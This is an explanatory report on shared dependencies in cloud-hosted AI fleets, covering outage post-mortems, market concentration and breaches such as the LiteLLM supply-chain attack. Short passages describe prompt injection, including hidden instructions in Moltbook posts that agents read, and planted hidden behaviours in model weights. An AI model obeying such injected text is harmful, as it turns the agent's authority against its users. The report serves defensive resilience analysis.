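# Single points of failure in cloud-hosted AI and the compromise of many autonomous systems at once

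## How a cloud-hosted AI system is built and what its users share

A cloud-hosted AI system runs its model in a provider's data centre, and users send it requests over a network. The largest models work this way because they need more memory and computing power than a laptop, a robot or a car usually carries. Many customers therefore depend on the same machines and software. A fault in these shared parts is mostly a nuisance for people typing questions, but it is more serious for autonomous systems, meaning software agents, robots and vehicles that choose and carry out actions without a person approving each one. All the autonomous systems that depend on the same model, operator or control service form a fleet, and a whole fleet can stop, make errors or come under an intruder's control at the same moment.

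A single point of failure is a component whose failure alone stops the whole system from working. A system is compromised if an attacker can read from, alter or command it, and a point of control is a component whose compromise alone lets an attacker direct many systems. A component can be one without being the other. Losing the only power line into a data centre can stop everything inside, but controlling that line doesn't let an attacker command the machines. An attacker with the secret key that marks software updates as genuine can command every machine that accepts those updates, but the machines keep running if the key goes missing for a day.

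### One request, there and back

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to repair a failing test in a company's software. The request starts on the programmer's laptop, which runs the agent's harness. This is the software around a model that gives it memory, tools, credentials and permission to act. The model itself runs elsewhere. Without a harness, a language model only turns text into more text. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), agentic AI also chooses its own means to a goal that the user sets, calls on tools and other AIs, and acts directly on outside systems, for instance by making payments. It does nearly all of this through the harness.

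For the failing test, the harness combines its instructions, the conversation, a list of available tools and the relevant code into one message. It usually resends the conversation history with each request because the model retains nothing between requests.

The message goes to a gateway, a server that admits requests, counts them against a quota and picks the model and data centre that will handle them. Providers run gateways, and large customers often put their own in front of the provider's. The gateway consults an identity service, which checks the agent's credential and returns the associated account and permissions. A similar service often issues the credentials the agent uses to open the code repository or a mailbox.

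The serving software then cuts the text into tokens (words or fragments of words), groups the request with other customers' requests to keep the hardware busy, and runs the batch through the model. The model weights are the billions of numbers, learned in training, that determine which token is likely to come next. Providers load identical copies of the weights onto many accelerators, the specialised chips that do the arithmetic. A single copy of a large model takes up several chips. The accelerators depend on the data centre for power, cooling, storage and a network.

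The answer returns by the same route. If it contains an instruction to use a tool, such as rerunning the tests, the harness decides whether to allow it. If allowed, the harness runs the tool on the laptop and sends the result as a new request. One repair can take dozens of these rounds.

The update channel delivers new versions of the harness, the serving software, the weights and their settings. Requests do not pass through it, but every request depends on what it last delivered. The update channel and the identity service are both part of the control plane, the services that configure, authorise and update other systems.

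Different organisations own different parts of a cloud-hosted AI system. Reed and colleagues trace a chain from the developer who trains a model, through deployers who adapt it (typically on cloud infrastructure), to the user, and then to a recipient who feels the effects but had no part in producing them. Developers know their models' limitations but not how customers will use the models, and users may never hear of those limitations. Reed and colleagues conclude that no single actor has a complete picture of the system, so an operator can easily share a layer with thousands of others without knowing it.

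### What runs on the device

How much of this happens in the cloud depends mainly on how long the system can wait for an answer. A coding agent can wait several seconds, so a hosted model does the reasoning. The agent's files, harness and tests are usually on the user's laptop or a rented machine.

A warehouse robot cannot wait for a remote server's reply before avoiding a person's foot, so motor control and obstacle detection run on board. Fleet-management software, on a server in the building or in the cloud, assigns jobs and keeps the robots out of each other's way. If the warehouse uses a hosted language model at all, the model probably does less urgent work, such as interpreting orders.

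A robotaxi at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 14 metres every second, so perception, planning, steering and braking run in the car. The cloud assigns rides, distributes maps, connects the car to remote staff who help with unusual scenes, and supplies new software.

A lost connection therefore stops the coding agent's reasoning at once, while the robotaxi can still steer and brake. But moving the model on board removes only the dependence on the request path. The cars in a fleet normally run the same software release, delivered through the same update channel, so a flaw in that release's perception model is present in every car whether or not the network is up.

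### Loss of service, wrong output and compromise

A hosted system can fail by giving no answer, by answering too late to be useful, or by giving a wrong answer on time and in the right format. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) argues that resilience rules for banks and other financial firms check for missing or late answers and tend to miss wrong ones. Shelby's example is a credit-scoring model at a firm that gradually takes on a new kind of customer. The model scores every application within its time limit and every availability gauge stays green, but the scores fit the new customers less and less well.

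A provider can cause the same thing by changing a hosted model, and customers who see only its external interface are unlikely to notice. Shelby recommends watching the inputs for drift, checking outputs against cases with known answers, and deciding in advance how bad the answers must get before the service counts as down. This is sound advice, but Shelby concedes that it is much harder to follow for a model that someone else hosts.

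A system can be compromised without showing any symptoms. An attacker who controls a component may shut it down or corrupt its answers, but may also leave every answer correct and copy the data. In prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in text that an agent will read. The attack starts as a kind of wrong output, because the model treats the outsider's text as a legitimate instruction. If the harness then acts on that output, the outsider is using the agent's authority, which is everything the agent has the permission and the ability to do.

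Each layer on the request path can fail in all of these ways, and so can the update channel.

| Layer | Loss of service | Wrong output | Compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device | Computer crashes or battery dies | Faulty sensor or out-of-date file | Intruder uses local files and tools |
| Harness | Program hangs or loops | Part of the history goes missing | Intruder acts with the agent's credentials |
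| Gateway | All traffic stalls | Requests go to the wrong model version | Intruder reads or rewrites traffic |
| Identity service | Nobody can log in | An agent gets another agent's permissions | Intruder issues valid credentials |
| Serving software | Queue overflows | A bug garbles tokens or swaps answers | Intruder reads many customers' requests |
| Model weights | File fails to load | Every copy repeats the same error | Attacker has planted a hidden behaviour |
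| Accelerators | Chips fail or run short | Silent arithmetic errors | Intruder reads data left in chip memory |
| Data centre | Power, cooling or network fails | Damaged storage supplies bad data | Intruder takes over the machines |
| Update channel | A bad release stops devices from starting | A release changes behaviour without notice | Attacker's code arrives as a genuine update |

A remedy for one kind of failure often does nothing for another. Switching to a second data centre restores service after a power failure but does not fix a defect in the model's weights, because the second site holds the same weights. If an attacker can issue valid credentials, the second site will probably accept those too. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, use the term "single-model systemic risk" for the case where hundreds of applications rest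 on one model. If that model's output is biased, the bias appears in hiring, lending and content moderation at the same time, and adding servers does not remove it.

### How few suppliers there are

Economists measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage market share. A monopoly scores 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, so a score of 2,500 corresponds to four firms. United States agencies call a market highly concentrated if its score is above 1,800.

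*Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports estimates by the market researcher Synergy Research Group. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon Web Services (AWS) had 26% of the $168 billion worldwide cloud market, Microsoft had 19% and Google had 16%. Their combined share was 61%, down from 62% a year earlier. Over that year, Google gained three percentage points and AWS lost three. Adding the squares of all the published shares gives a concentration index of about 1,350, equivalent to a market split equally among seven to eight firms. *Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu, 2026), a study of the whole AI supply chain, gives a similar figure of 1,410.

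Cloud markets look more concentrated when they are defined more narrowly. *Cloud Services Market Investigation* (2025), from Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, examined the market for infrastructure services, the raw processing, storage and networking that customers rent, in the United Kingdom and the European Economic Area. It put the 2024 market shares of Microsoft and AWS at 30–40% each and Google's at 5–10%. Even the low ends of those ranges give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of 1,825.

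For models, the measured concentration depends heavily on what is counted. Akimitsu measures usage, finds it spread over a dozen providers and gets an index near 1,150, equivalent to almost nine equal firms. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a paper on the prices of hosted models, puts the index at 2,086 in early 2026, down from 4,558 three years before, with four firms holding 81% of the market. The paper calls this moderately concentrated, which is correct under an older American threshold of 2,500 for high concentration, but the market is highly concentrated under the current threshold. Business spending is more concentrated. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) gives Anthropic 40% of it in 2025, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%, so the index is at least 2,770, equivalent to fewer than four equal firms. These shares call for some caution because they also appear in a survey by Menlo Ventures, an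 investor in Anthropic.

These firms also depend on one another for computing power. According to the research institute Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, though its data do not cover every chip. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the computing power they use. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. A customer who adds a second model may therefore still rely on the same data centres.

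According to Akimitsu, the index rises steeply further up the supply chain, to 4,174 for the memory that accelerators need, 8,100 for the packaging of advanced chips and 10,000 for the machines that print them. These bottlenecks limit how many new accelerators anyone can buy but do not switch off those already running, so these figures are less relevant to a sudden failure across a fleet than the cloud and model figures.

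Fewer than 1% of customers change cloud provider in a year, the CMA found, and the large ones that use several clouds still spend most of their money with one. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* found that 11% of business teams that use language models changed supplier over a year, while 66% moved to a newer model from a supplier they already had. Moving between clouds has become somewhat easier. *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more to ease cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the two firms have linked their data centres directly to rivals', starting with Google, and dropped the fees for customers who take their data elsewhere. The CMA next wants both firms to make logins and access, which the identity service handles, easier to manage across clouds. A customer has no working backup if it can copy its data to another cloud but cannot log its agents in there.

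### A fleet of 10,000 agents

Market concentration figures cover all buyers together. If a fleet sends every request to one model, its own Herfindahl-Hirschman index at the model layer is 10,000, the maximum, however many other models are on sale.

A hypothetical company runs 10,000 agents. Each agent has its own device, its own copy of the harness and its own credential. All of them use one hosted model, reach it through one gateway, and get new versions of the harness from one update service. Each agent sends six requests a minute, so the gateway carries 1,000 a second. If the provider releases a faulty version of the model and withdraws it ten minutes later, the agents will have received 600,000 answers from it.

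The average number of agents out of action does not show the effect of sharing a gateway. Suppose that each device has a 1% chance of failing on a given day, independently of the others, and that nothing else breaks. About 100 of the 10,000 agents are then out of action each day, and the number is almost always between 70 and 130. Now suppose that the devices never fail but the gateway is down one day in a hundred. The average is still 100 agents a day, but all 10,000 are out on the same day and none on the other 99. A repair crew that can handle 200 agents a day could easily keep up with the independent faults but would be no help in a gateway failure.

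The main measure of a compromise is its reach, the share of a fleet it can affect. In a fleet of 10,000 devices, an intruder who is on one device and cannot spread from it has a reach of 0.01%. An intruder in the gateway or the update service can have a reach of 100%. An intruder in the gateway can read and rewrite traffic for as long as the access lasts. An intruder in the update service can install software on the 10,000 devices, and that software stays there after the company has cleaned up the update service. A hidden behaviour in the model also reaches all 10,000 agents in principle, but it shows only in those that receive the input that triggers it. If one agent in fifty receives such an input on a given day, 200 agents misbehave and the other 9,800 look healthy.

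## Single points of failure and hidden shared dependencies

The company with 10,000 agents could add a second gateway and a second model provider, but any component that both paths need would still be a single point of failure.

Reliability engineers identify single points of failure using cut sets. A cut set is a set of failures that together are enough to stop the system, and it is minimal if removing any one failure means the rest are not enough. A component is a single point of failure if its failure alone is a cut set.

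A system might have two gateways, either of which can carry all the traffic, and one identity service that both consult for every request. Its minimal cut sets are {gateway A, gateway B} and {identity service}. If failures are independent, each set's contribution to downtime is the product of the fractions of time its members are down, and the system's downtime is roughly the sum of these contributions. If each component is down 0.1% of the time, simultaneous gateway failures cause about 32 seconds of downtime a year, and the identity service causes almost nine hours. A third gateway would eliminate most of the 32 seconds but would not reduce the downtime caused by the identity service.

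A shared configuration system is easier to overlook because no request passes through it. If it stops sending updates, both gateways keep running on their last settings. If it sends out a bad file, both gateways load it and stop. Only the second failure is a cut set, so a list of cut sets has to name the kind of failure as well as the component.

OpenAI had two outages within a week. On 21 July 2026 an infrastructure provider restarted a database behind OpenAI's identity service. OpenAI reports that some users could not log in to ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex or the platform for its API (the interface through which other programs use its models) for 22 minutes, and again for ten minutes that afternoon. People already signed in to ChatGPT could still use it, and API requests still worked. Four days later a configuration update was incompatible with the running version of an internal service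 and caused errors across the same three products. Engineers undid the update after 51 minutes. According to OpenAI, a bug in the deployment system then let an automated process reapply it, which caused another 34 minutes of errors.

Whether the identity service was a single point of failure on 21 July depends on what counts as stopping. It wasn't one for an agent with a long-lived credential. If a fleet's credentials each last an hour and expire at evenly spread times, a 22-minute outage locks out about 37% of the agents, and an hour-long outage locks out all of them.

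### Two providers at 99.5%

Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* reports that, by the companies' own figures, uptime over the 90 days to early September 2026 was 99.64% for ChatGPT and 99.4% for Claude's website. A round figure of 99.5% is therefore reasonable for a hosted model, which amounts to 43.8 hours of downtime a year.

Let *u* be the share of time that each of two providers is down, and let *β* be the fraction of that downtime that comes from a cause they share. Both are then down together for a share of the year close to

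*βu* + ((1 − *β*)*u*)²

The first term is downtime from shared causes, and the second is downtime from separate failures that happen to overlap. With *u* = 0.005 and no shared causes, both providers are down at once for 0.000025 of the time, or 13 minutes a year. If a tenth of each provider's downtime comes from shared causes, that rises to about 0.00052, or 4.6 hours a year.

| Providers | All down together, nothing shared | All down together, a tenth shared by all |
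|---|---|---|
| One | 43.8 hours a year | 43.8 hours a year |
| Two | 13 minutes | 4.6 hours |
| Three | 4 seconds | 4.4 hours |

A third provider adds almost no benefit in the right-hand column. The two terms of the formula are about equal when *β* equals *u*, which here is 0.5%. So once shared causes account for more than about 13 minutes of each provider's 44 hours of downtime, they produce more simultaneous downtime than coincidence does.

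Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for many websites, had a network failure lasting about three hours on 18 November 2025. The monitoring firm ThousandEyes lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the affected services. If the outage stopped both of them throughout, it made up 7% of a 44-hour yearly total of downtime, which is close to a tenth. TechTarget's *Cloud outages expected to be the new normal in 2026* advises companies to spread work across several clouds so that no single point of failure can disrupt them. That works only if the clouds share nothing that can stop them all. A customer with contracts at both OpenAI and Anthropic still depended on Cloudflare for both that day.

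### AWS, October 2025

Amazon's cloud, AWS, failed on 19 and 20 October 2025 because of a fault in a system meant to keep it redundant. The failure began in us-east-1, a region (a group of data centres in one area) in Northern Virginia. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces it to the address records of DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services use. Programs find DynamoDB by looking up its name in DNS, the system that translates names into network addresses. One program, the Planner, writes plans for which machines the name should lead to. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, run independently in separate data-centre zones and apply the plans.

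One Enactor checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in force, but then fell so far behind that the check was out of date. Meanwhile, a second Enactor applied a much newer plan and began deleting old ones. The slow Enactor then overwrote the new plan with its old one, which the second Enactor's clean-up deleted while it was in use. This left DynamoDB's name with no address, and the automation could not repair the record.

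Running three Enactors is a good defence against one of them crashing, but none crashed here. All three wrote to the same record, so an unlucky order of events between two healthy copies was enough to cause the failure.

Engineers restored the record after a little over two and a half hours, but the disruption lasted another twelve hours. The system that manages AWS's rented virtual machines keeps a lease on each physical server, and the leases had expired while DynamoDB was unreachable. When the system tried to renew them all at once, the work took so long that leases timed out before it finished, and each timeout added more work to the queue. Engineers had no established procedure for this and eventually throttled new work and restarted the system's hosts. Virtual machines that were already running kept working all night. A fleet of long-running agents could therefore have carried on if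 its agents didn't need DynamoDB, while a fleet that starts a new machine for every job would have stopped.

Some of the damage occurred far from Virginia. Redshift, AWS's data-analysis service, looked up certain users' groups through an identity service in us-east-1, whatever region the customer was in. For an hour and a half, those users could not run queries anywhere in the world. A customer who had placed everything in Frankfurt would have had no obvious way to know about that lookup. AWS's support site moved to another region as planned, but a subsystem there began returning invalid account data. The site was designed to handle that subsystem not responding, but not returning invalid data, so it locked out legitimate customers.

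### How one change reaches every region

CACM's *Beyond Downtime*, an article on the Google Cloud outage of 12 June 2025, recommends running important services in several regions, so that traffic can move when one fails. This is good protection against fires, floods and power cuts, but it would not have helped much in the June outage.

Google's Service Control checks whether each request is within its customer's quota and policy, and it runs separately in every region. On 29 May Google added code to it, releasing the code one region at a time as a standard precaution. Willison (2025) quotes Google's incident report, which explains that the new code would run only after a certain kind of policy change, so the gradual release never tested it. On 12 June someone made such a change, mistakenly leaving some fields blank, and Google's systems copied it to every region within seconds. In each region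 Service Control read the blank fields, crashed, restarted and crashed again. Google's customer Ventrata reposted the report, including the detail that the new code had an off switch, which shortens an outage but doesn't prevent one. ThousandEyes explains that Google's cloud had trouble authorising requests while Service Control was down. According to CACM, the disruption lasted three hours and also caused problems at OpenAI and Cloudflare.

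Cloudflare's own outage five months later took a similar course. Cloudflare (2025) describes a file of "features", traits a machine-learning model uses to judge whether a visitor is a person or a bot. A database query rebuilt the file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sent each new version to all its machines. On 18 November engineers were gradually changing permissions in the database, which made the query return duplicate rows. The file normally held about 60 features, but the duplicates pushed it past a fixed limit of 200, and the software that routes traffic crashed when it loaded the file. Machines with an older version of that software kept running but scored every visitor as a bot, so customers who had chosen to block bots turned real people away.

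In both cases engineers rolled out one change gradually (new code at Google, database permissions at Cloudflare), and it interacted with data that spread everywhere at once. Software is now routinely released in stages, but policy entries and data files often are not, because people think of them as content, even though an error in them can also stop a program.

If a service runs in three regions, and each is down 0.1% of the time for independent reasons, all three will be down together for an average of 0.03 seconds a year. If a global change also stops all three for three hours once in ten years, the average rises to 18 minutes a year, and adding more regions would barely reduce it.

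Slower distribution would help. Cloudflare's first automated test caught the problem three minutes after customers saw errors, so a ten-minute trial on 1% of its machines would probably have spared the other 99%. But Cloudflare sends the file out quickly because bots change their tactics quickly, and a delay leaves customers exposed for longer. Every new file would also need its own trial, because for a while the query produced good and bad files in turn.

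### 3 September 2026

The failures of ChatGPT, Claude and xAI's chatbot Grok on the morning of 3 September 2026 are harder to explain than the outages above, whose causes were identified in post-mortems. *Widespread AI outage underway* (Walker, 2026) notes that outages are common but that it is unusual for all three to go down at once.

| Service | Errors began (UTC) | Errors ended (UTC) | Cause the company gave |
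|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | About 13:23 | 16:16 | An "infrastructure issue" |
| Grok | 13:30 | About 17:00 | An outage at its Memphis compute centre |
| ChatGPT and Codex | 14:43 | 15:17, then a second spell | A routing error |

CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* and Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) report these times from the companies' status pages and statements. Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) reproduces Anthropic's updates, which list faults in versions of Mythos, Fable and Opus. Anthropic announced within about 15 minutes that it had found the cause, but never gave the cause in those updates. OpenAI marked its incident as resolved and warned that some people who control Codex remotely might have to pair their phones again. Users also complained about Google's Gemini, but Google's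 service history showed no incident. Xinhua found no public confirmation of a common cause.

The failures of 3 September could have been pure coincidence, and how likely that is depends on what counts as an outage. Based on the published uptimes for ChatGPT and Claude, and assuming 99.5% uptime for Grok and two hours for a typical outage, three independent services would all be down together about once in 700 years. If every official incident counts, however small, all three would overlap more than once a year. That estimate uses January 2026 figures from the outage tracker IsDown, which recorded about 89 hours of incidents at Anthropic (12% of the month) and 45 at OpenAI (6%). It also assumes Grok has incidents 3% of the time, which is a guess, since IsDown recorded none for xAI that month. The failures of 3 September were large, so the true frequency is probably closer to once in 700 years.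 But outages also tend to bunch in working hours, when load climbs and engineers release changes. If they all fell within the same third of the week's hours, the first estimate would change to about once in 80 years.

A hidden dependency would make the overlap much less surprising, and two of the three services, Claude and Grok, have a good candidate. Willison (2026) quotes a securities filing in which SpaceX, xAI's parent company, says that Anthropic rents computing capacity at its Colossus and Colossus II sites for $1.25 billion a month. Both sites are in the Memphis area. Claude's errors began within minutes of Grok's, and after the Memphis outage the company apologised to its "impacted compute partners". IsDown's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) reports, in a machine-written summary, that Claude's users saw "overloaded" errors, which a sudden loss of capacity would produce.

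Some evidence also points against this. Constantin (2026) reports in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* that SpaceX had trouble linking Colossus 1 to its other data centres and rented it out, so Claude and Grok may run in different halls. A power or network fault could still affect both. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI blamed an outside supplier when WIRED asked, according to a repost of WIRED's report on fast-feed.

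It is unclear whether the three outages shared a cause. CircleID notes that Microsoft's cloud, AWS and Cloudflare had reported no major incident at the time. 0dev's *Major AI Providers Experience Simultaneous Global Outages* mentions a spike in error reports about several clouds on the complaints site Downdetector, but people who can't reach a chatbot often blame the wrong company. The three different explanations don't rule out a shared cause, because one fault can produce different symptoms. According to OpenAI, a single configuration rollout on 2 June 2026 used up capacity that several of its products shared. The API slowed down, Codex turned users away as if they had exceeded their quotas, and ChatGPT logins failed. Upstream causes may also become known only later, as when an OpenAI write-up traced its errors of 23 July to an infrastructure provider whose maintenance had removed network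 routes by mistake.

The remaining explanation is displaced traffic, in which users leave a failed service and overload another. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI ChatGPT Down* reports that activity at rival chatbots rose during another ChatGPT outage, though it gives no figures. Displacement hardly fits Claude and Grok, which failed seven minutes apart. It fits ChatGPT better, because ChatGPT's trouble began 80 minutes after Claude's. But OpenAI blamed a routing error, which an influx of users could make worse but wouldn't cause by itself. OpenAI reports that a routing change on 14 July sent too much web traffic to a small part of its capacity and overloaded it for 40 minutes.

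The most plausible explanation is that Grok and Claude failed from a shared cause in Memphis while OpenAI had a separate fault, which would be only a modest coincidence. Claude and Grok were down together for about two and three-quarter hours. At January's rate of 14 incidents a month, there is about a 5% chance that an OpenAI incident would begin in a window that long. The Next Web's *OpenAI hit by another outage as ChatGPT, Codex, and APIs stumble together* (2026) counted four incidents in four days in late July, and at that rate the chance is about 11%. Engineers do misread such coincidences. During Cloudflare's outage, its status page, which runs on another company's machines, happened to fail too, and some of the Cloudflare team took the two failures for an attack.

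The cause of the outages made no difference that morning to a customer with Claude as its main model and ChatGPT as its backup. The outages overlapped for at least 34 minutes, more than two and a half times the 13 minutes calculated for a whole year on the assumption that the two services fail independently.

### When failover overloads the survivor

Failover moves work from a failed component to a healthy one, which needs enough spare capacity to take it. If two equal regions share a load, each must normally run at no more than half its capacity so that either can carry the whole load alone. With *n* equal regions the limit is (*n* − 1)/*n*, so four regions can each run at up to 75%. Above that limit, the loss of any one region can overload the rest and bring them down, which makes each region a single point of failure.

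Requests to OpenAI's services slowed and failed on 19 July 2026 after maintenance by its cloud provider removed one copy of a regional database behind an internal identity service. The remaining copies could not handle the full load. Caches, which store recent answers to save the database from repeating lookups, became less effective, and this put more load on the surrounding services. According to OpenAI, automatic failover moved too little traffic out of the region, and protective controls began to reject requests. Service started to recover after 38 minutes, when engineers redirected traffic by hand.

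AWS had the opposite problem in October 2025, when automatic failover removed too much capacity. Its load balancers, which spread traffic over many machines, use health checks to choose which machines receive traffic. During the recovery, the checks tested new machines before their network settings had arrived, so healthy machines alternated between failing and passing. The extra work slowed the checks down, and automatic failover then took whole zones out of use, leaving some customers with too little capacity for their traffic. AWS restored the capacity by switching automatic failover off. It has since promised to limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove during failover, while OpenAI has promised failover that moves more traffic without human help. Both changes make sense, but too strict a limit could leave traffic waiting for people to move it, and too much automatic failover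 could take healthy machines out of use.

Failover can also set off defences that block legitimate traffic. During the 23 July incident, OpenAI moved traffic away from the damaged region. Later that day, the provider's automatic protection against floods of junk traffic came on in other regions and dropped legitimate requests. The write-up doesn't give the trigger, but a large volume of redirected or returning traffic would look much like a flood.

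Retries make the shortage worse. Suppose the company's 10,000 agents, which send 1,000 requests a second, lose their main provider and switch to a backup account that allows 200 a second. If each agent tries a rejected request up to three more times, the backup receives about 3,700 requests a second and still accepts only 200. Rejecting requests also takes work, so the backup may complete fewer than 200. Retries can also overload a service as it recovers. Ten minutes after Cloudflare restored its main traffic, a backlog of login attempts, including many retries, overwhelmed its dashboard for another 50 minutes.

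Failover is harder between companies than within one, because nobody plans capacity for the whole market. If Anthropic's 40% share of business spending is a rough guide to its load, and all of that work moved to the other providers in proportion to their size, each would receive 67% more work than usual. To absorb it, they would have to keep 40% of their accelerators idle on an ordinary day. Accelerators are too scarce and expensive for that, so a backup contract without reserved capacity is likely to fail when everyone else needs theirs.

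## Points of control: how one breach can command many systems

As far as anyone has shown, the outages described so far were accidents. An attacker who takes over a shared component can use it to do things that an accident would not, and most measures that keep a fleet running through an outage do little to prevent this.

An operator can find a fleet's points of control by asking, for each component, which systems an attacker could command by controlling that component alone. The resulting list differs from a list of cut sets because redundancy protects against failures but gives intruders more ways in. A fleet with two gateways stops only if both fail, but an intruder who breaches either one can read and rewrite the traffic passing through it. If each gateway independently has a 1% chance of being breached in a year, the chance of at least one breach is about 2% with two gateways and 3%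 with three.

Often the backup gateway isn't independent of the primary. If administrators log in to both with the same credential, anyone who steals it controls both, so the backup gives no protection against that theft.

Users notice an outage within minutes, but an intruder can leave everything working and stay for weeks. An intruder can also choose when to act. Two independent providers are rarely down together by chance, but an attacker with access to both can stop them together, or wait until one is down and stop the other. An attacker also picks the commands that do the most damage or earn the most money, whereas a broken component makes errors at random. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) write that a deliberate attack "turns every parameter of nature into an attacker's choice", while they treat a bad update as a shock whose timing nobody chooses.

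### Identity services and signing keys

Cloud services recognise a user by a token, a digital pass that an identity service signs with a secret key. Anyone who holds the key can forge tokens for other users. In May and June 2023, a group that investigators link to China forged tokens with a Microsoft key created in 2016. According to the US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), the group got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

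Microsoft had made the key for consumer accounts, but a flaw in its checks let the key work for business mailboxes too. The key should also have been retired by then. Microsoft had been replacing such keys by hand, but it stopped in 2021 after the procedure contributed to a major outage, so the old key stayed valid. When the Board reported, Microsoft still didn't know how the group had obtained the key.

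The State Department, not Microsoft, noticed the intrusion, about a month after it began. The department detected it because it paid for more detailed logs and had written its own alert for unusual access to mailboxes.

A flaw in a shared identity service can expose many organizations' systems without an attacker having to steal a key. In July 2025 the security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found such a flaw (CVE-2025-55241) in Entra ID, the service businesses use to log in to Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's own services use internal tokens to act on behalf of users, and an old interface accepted these tokens without properly checking which customer they came from. *One Token to Rule Them All* (Mollema, 2025) explains that a token from his own test account would have let him act as an administrator at almost any other Entra ID customer in the world. Microsoft fixed the flaw within days of his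 report and found no sign of abuse in its internal records. Customers could not fully check this themselves, because reading their data through the flaw would have left no trace in their own logs.

Agents often get their credentials from the same services as people. An attacker with administrator access to such a service could therefore widen the permissions of a company's existing agents or register new ones, and both changes would look like ordinary administration.

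### Agent platforms

Moltbook is a social network where AI agents post and chat. In early 2026 the cloud security company Wiz found that a misconfigured database let outsiders read and change everything on the platform. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the exposed data included 1.5 million tokens, 35,000 email addresses and private messages. Anyone with those tokens could have impersonated any agent on the site, according to Neowin's *Moltbook had an exposed database with over 20,000 emails*.

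The figure of 1.5 million tokens overstates the number of separate victims, since Wiz found only about 17,000 people behind the agents, or one for every 88 tokens. It is also a poor measure of how much authority an attacker would have gained. 404 Media reported that the database would let anyone take control of the agents "to post whatever they want", which fairly describes what a Moltbook token allows. The token does not give access to the computer the agent runs on or to its owner's mailbox.

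According to Neowin, some of the 4,060 exposed private conversations contained working credentials for OpenAI accounts in plain text, which an attacker could also have used outside Moltbook. After a first fix, Wiz could still alter existing posts. Agents on the site read posts as input, so an attacker could have hidden instructions in posts that many agents would read, without using a token. How many would have followed the instructions depends on their models and harnesses.

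### Device clouds

The software engineer Sammy Azdoufal wanted to steer his DJI Romo robot vacuum with a PlayStation controller. According to Fortune (2026), he used an AI coding assistant to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers, and extracted the token that proved he owned it. The servers then treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries. Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums* reports that the credentials also gave him live camera feeds, microphone audio and maps of strangers' homes.

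Azdoufal used his own valid token, and the servers identified him correctly but didn't check which vacuums belonged to him. Security measures on the individual vacuums would not have helped much, because the commands would have come from DJI's cloud, and the vacuums were designed to accept commands from it.

Azdoufal reported the flaw to the news site The Verge and did not exploit it. Gadget Review's *How a Software Engineer Gained Control of 7,000 Robot Vacuums* says that DJI had found the problem itself in late January 2026 and released automatic updates on 8 and 10 February. The first patch did not reach all of DJI's servers. According to DroneXL (2026), a DJI spokesperson told The Verge that the flaw was fixed, but shortly afterwards Azdoufal showed that thousands of vacuums, including the journalist's own review unit, were still sending him data. Azdoufal also said that at least two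 other vulnerabilities remained open after the February patches. A manufacturer can fix a flaw on its central servers without visiting customers' homes, but the fix is complete only when every server has it.

### LiteLLM, March 2026

LiteLLM is open-source gateway software that connects a company's agents to more than a hundred models through one interface. This makes it easy to switch providers during an outage, but credentials for several providers tend to sit on one machine. Each backup provider the company adds gives an attacker who breaches that machine another credential to steal.

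The March compromise began with another product, the security scanner Trivy, which software teams run automatically to check their code for known weaknesses. Attackers got into Trivy's release system and stole a privileged token. According to Pluto Security's *Analyzing the Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM*, Trivy's team disclosed the breach on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but did not replace them completely, and the attackers kept some access. On 19 March they released a malicious version of the scanner and redirected 76 of the 77 version labels of a companion tool to malicious code. The code copied passwords and keys from every build system that ran it. It did this before the real scan started, so the scan appeared to finish normally.

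LiteLLM's build system installed the newest version of Trivy each time it ran. JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* points out that the system didn't require a specific version or check that the file was the expected one. This let the attackers get the token for publishing LiteLLM on PyPI, the public registry from which Python programmers download packages.

On 24 March, at 10:39 UTC, they used it to upload two malicious releases, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to PyPI, bypassing LiteLLM's release procedure. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) lists what the malware looked for: cloud credentials for Amazon, Google and Microsoft, keys for logging in to other machines, database passwords, and any secrets in a program's settings. The malware encrypted what it found and sent it to a web address made to resemble LiteLLM's.

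The malware in version 1.82.8 also ran every time Python started on the machine, even for programs that didn't use LiteLLM. A mistake in this feature exposed the attack, which might otherwise have gone unnoticed for much longer. The malware started a new copy of Python, which started the malware again, and the cycle repeated until one programmer's machine ran out of memory. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* describes how he traced the problem to the package and published his findings.

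PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) puts the time from upload to removal at two hours and 32 minutes. LiteLLM puts it at about 40 minutes, but PyPI's figure is probably right because PyPI removed the releases itself and gives a more detailed timeline.

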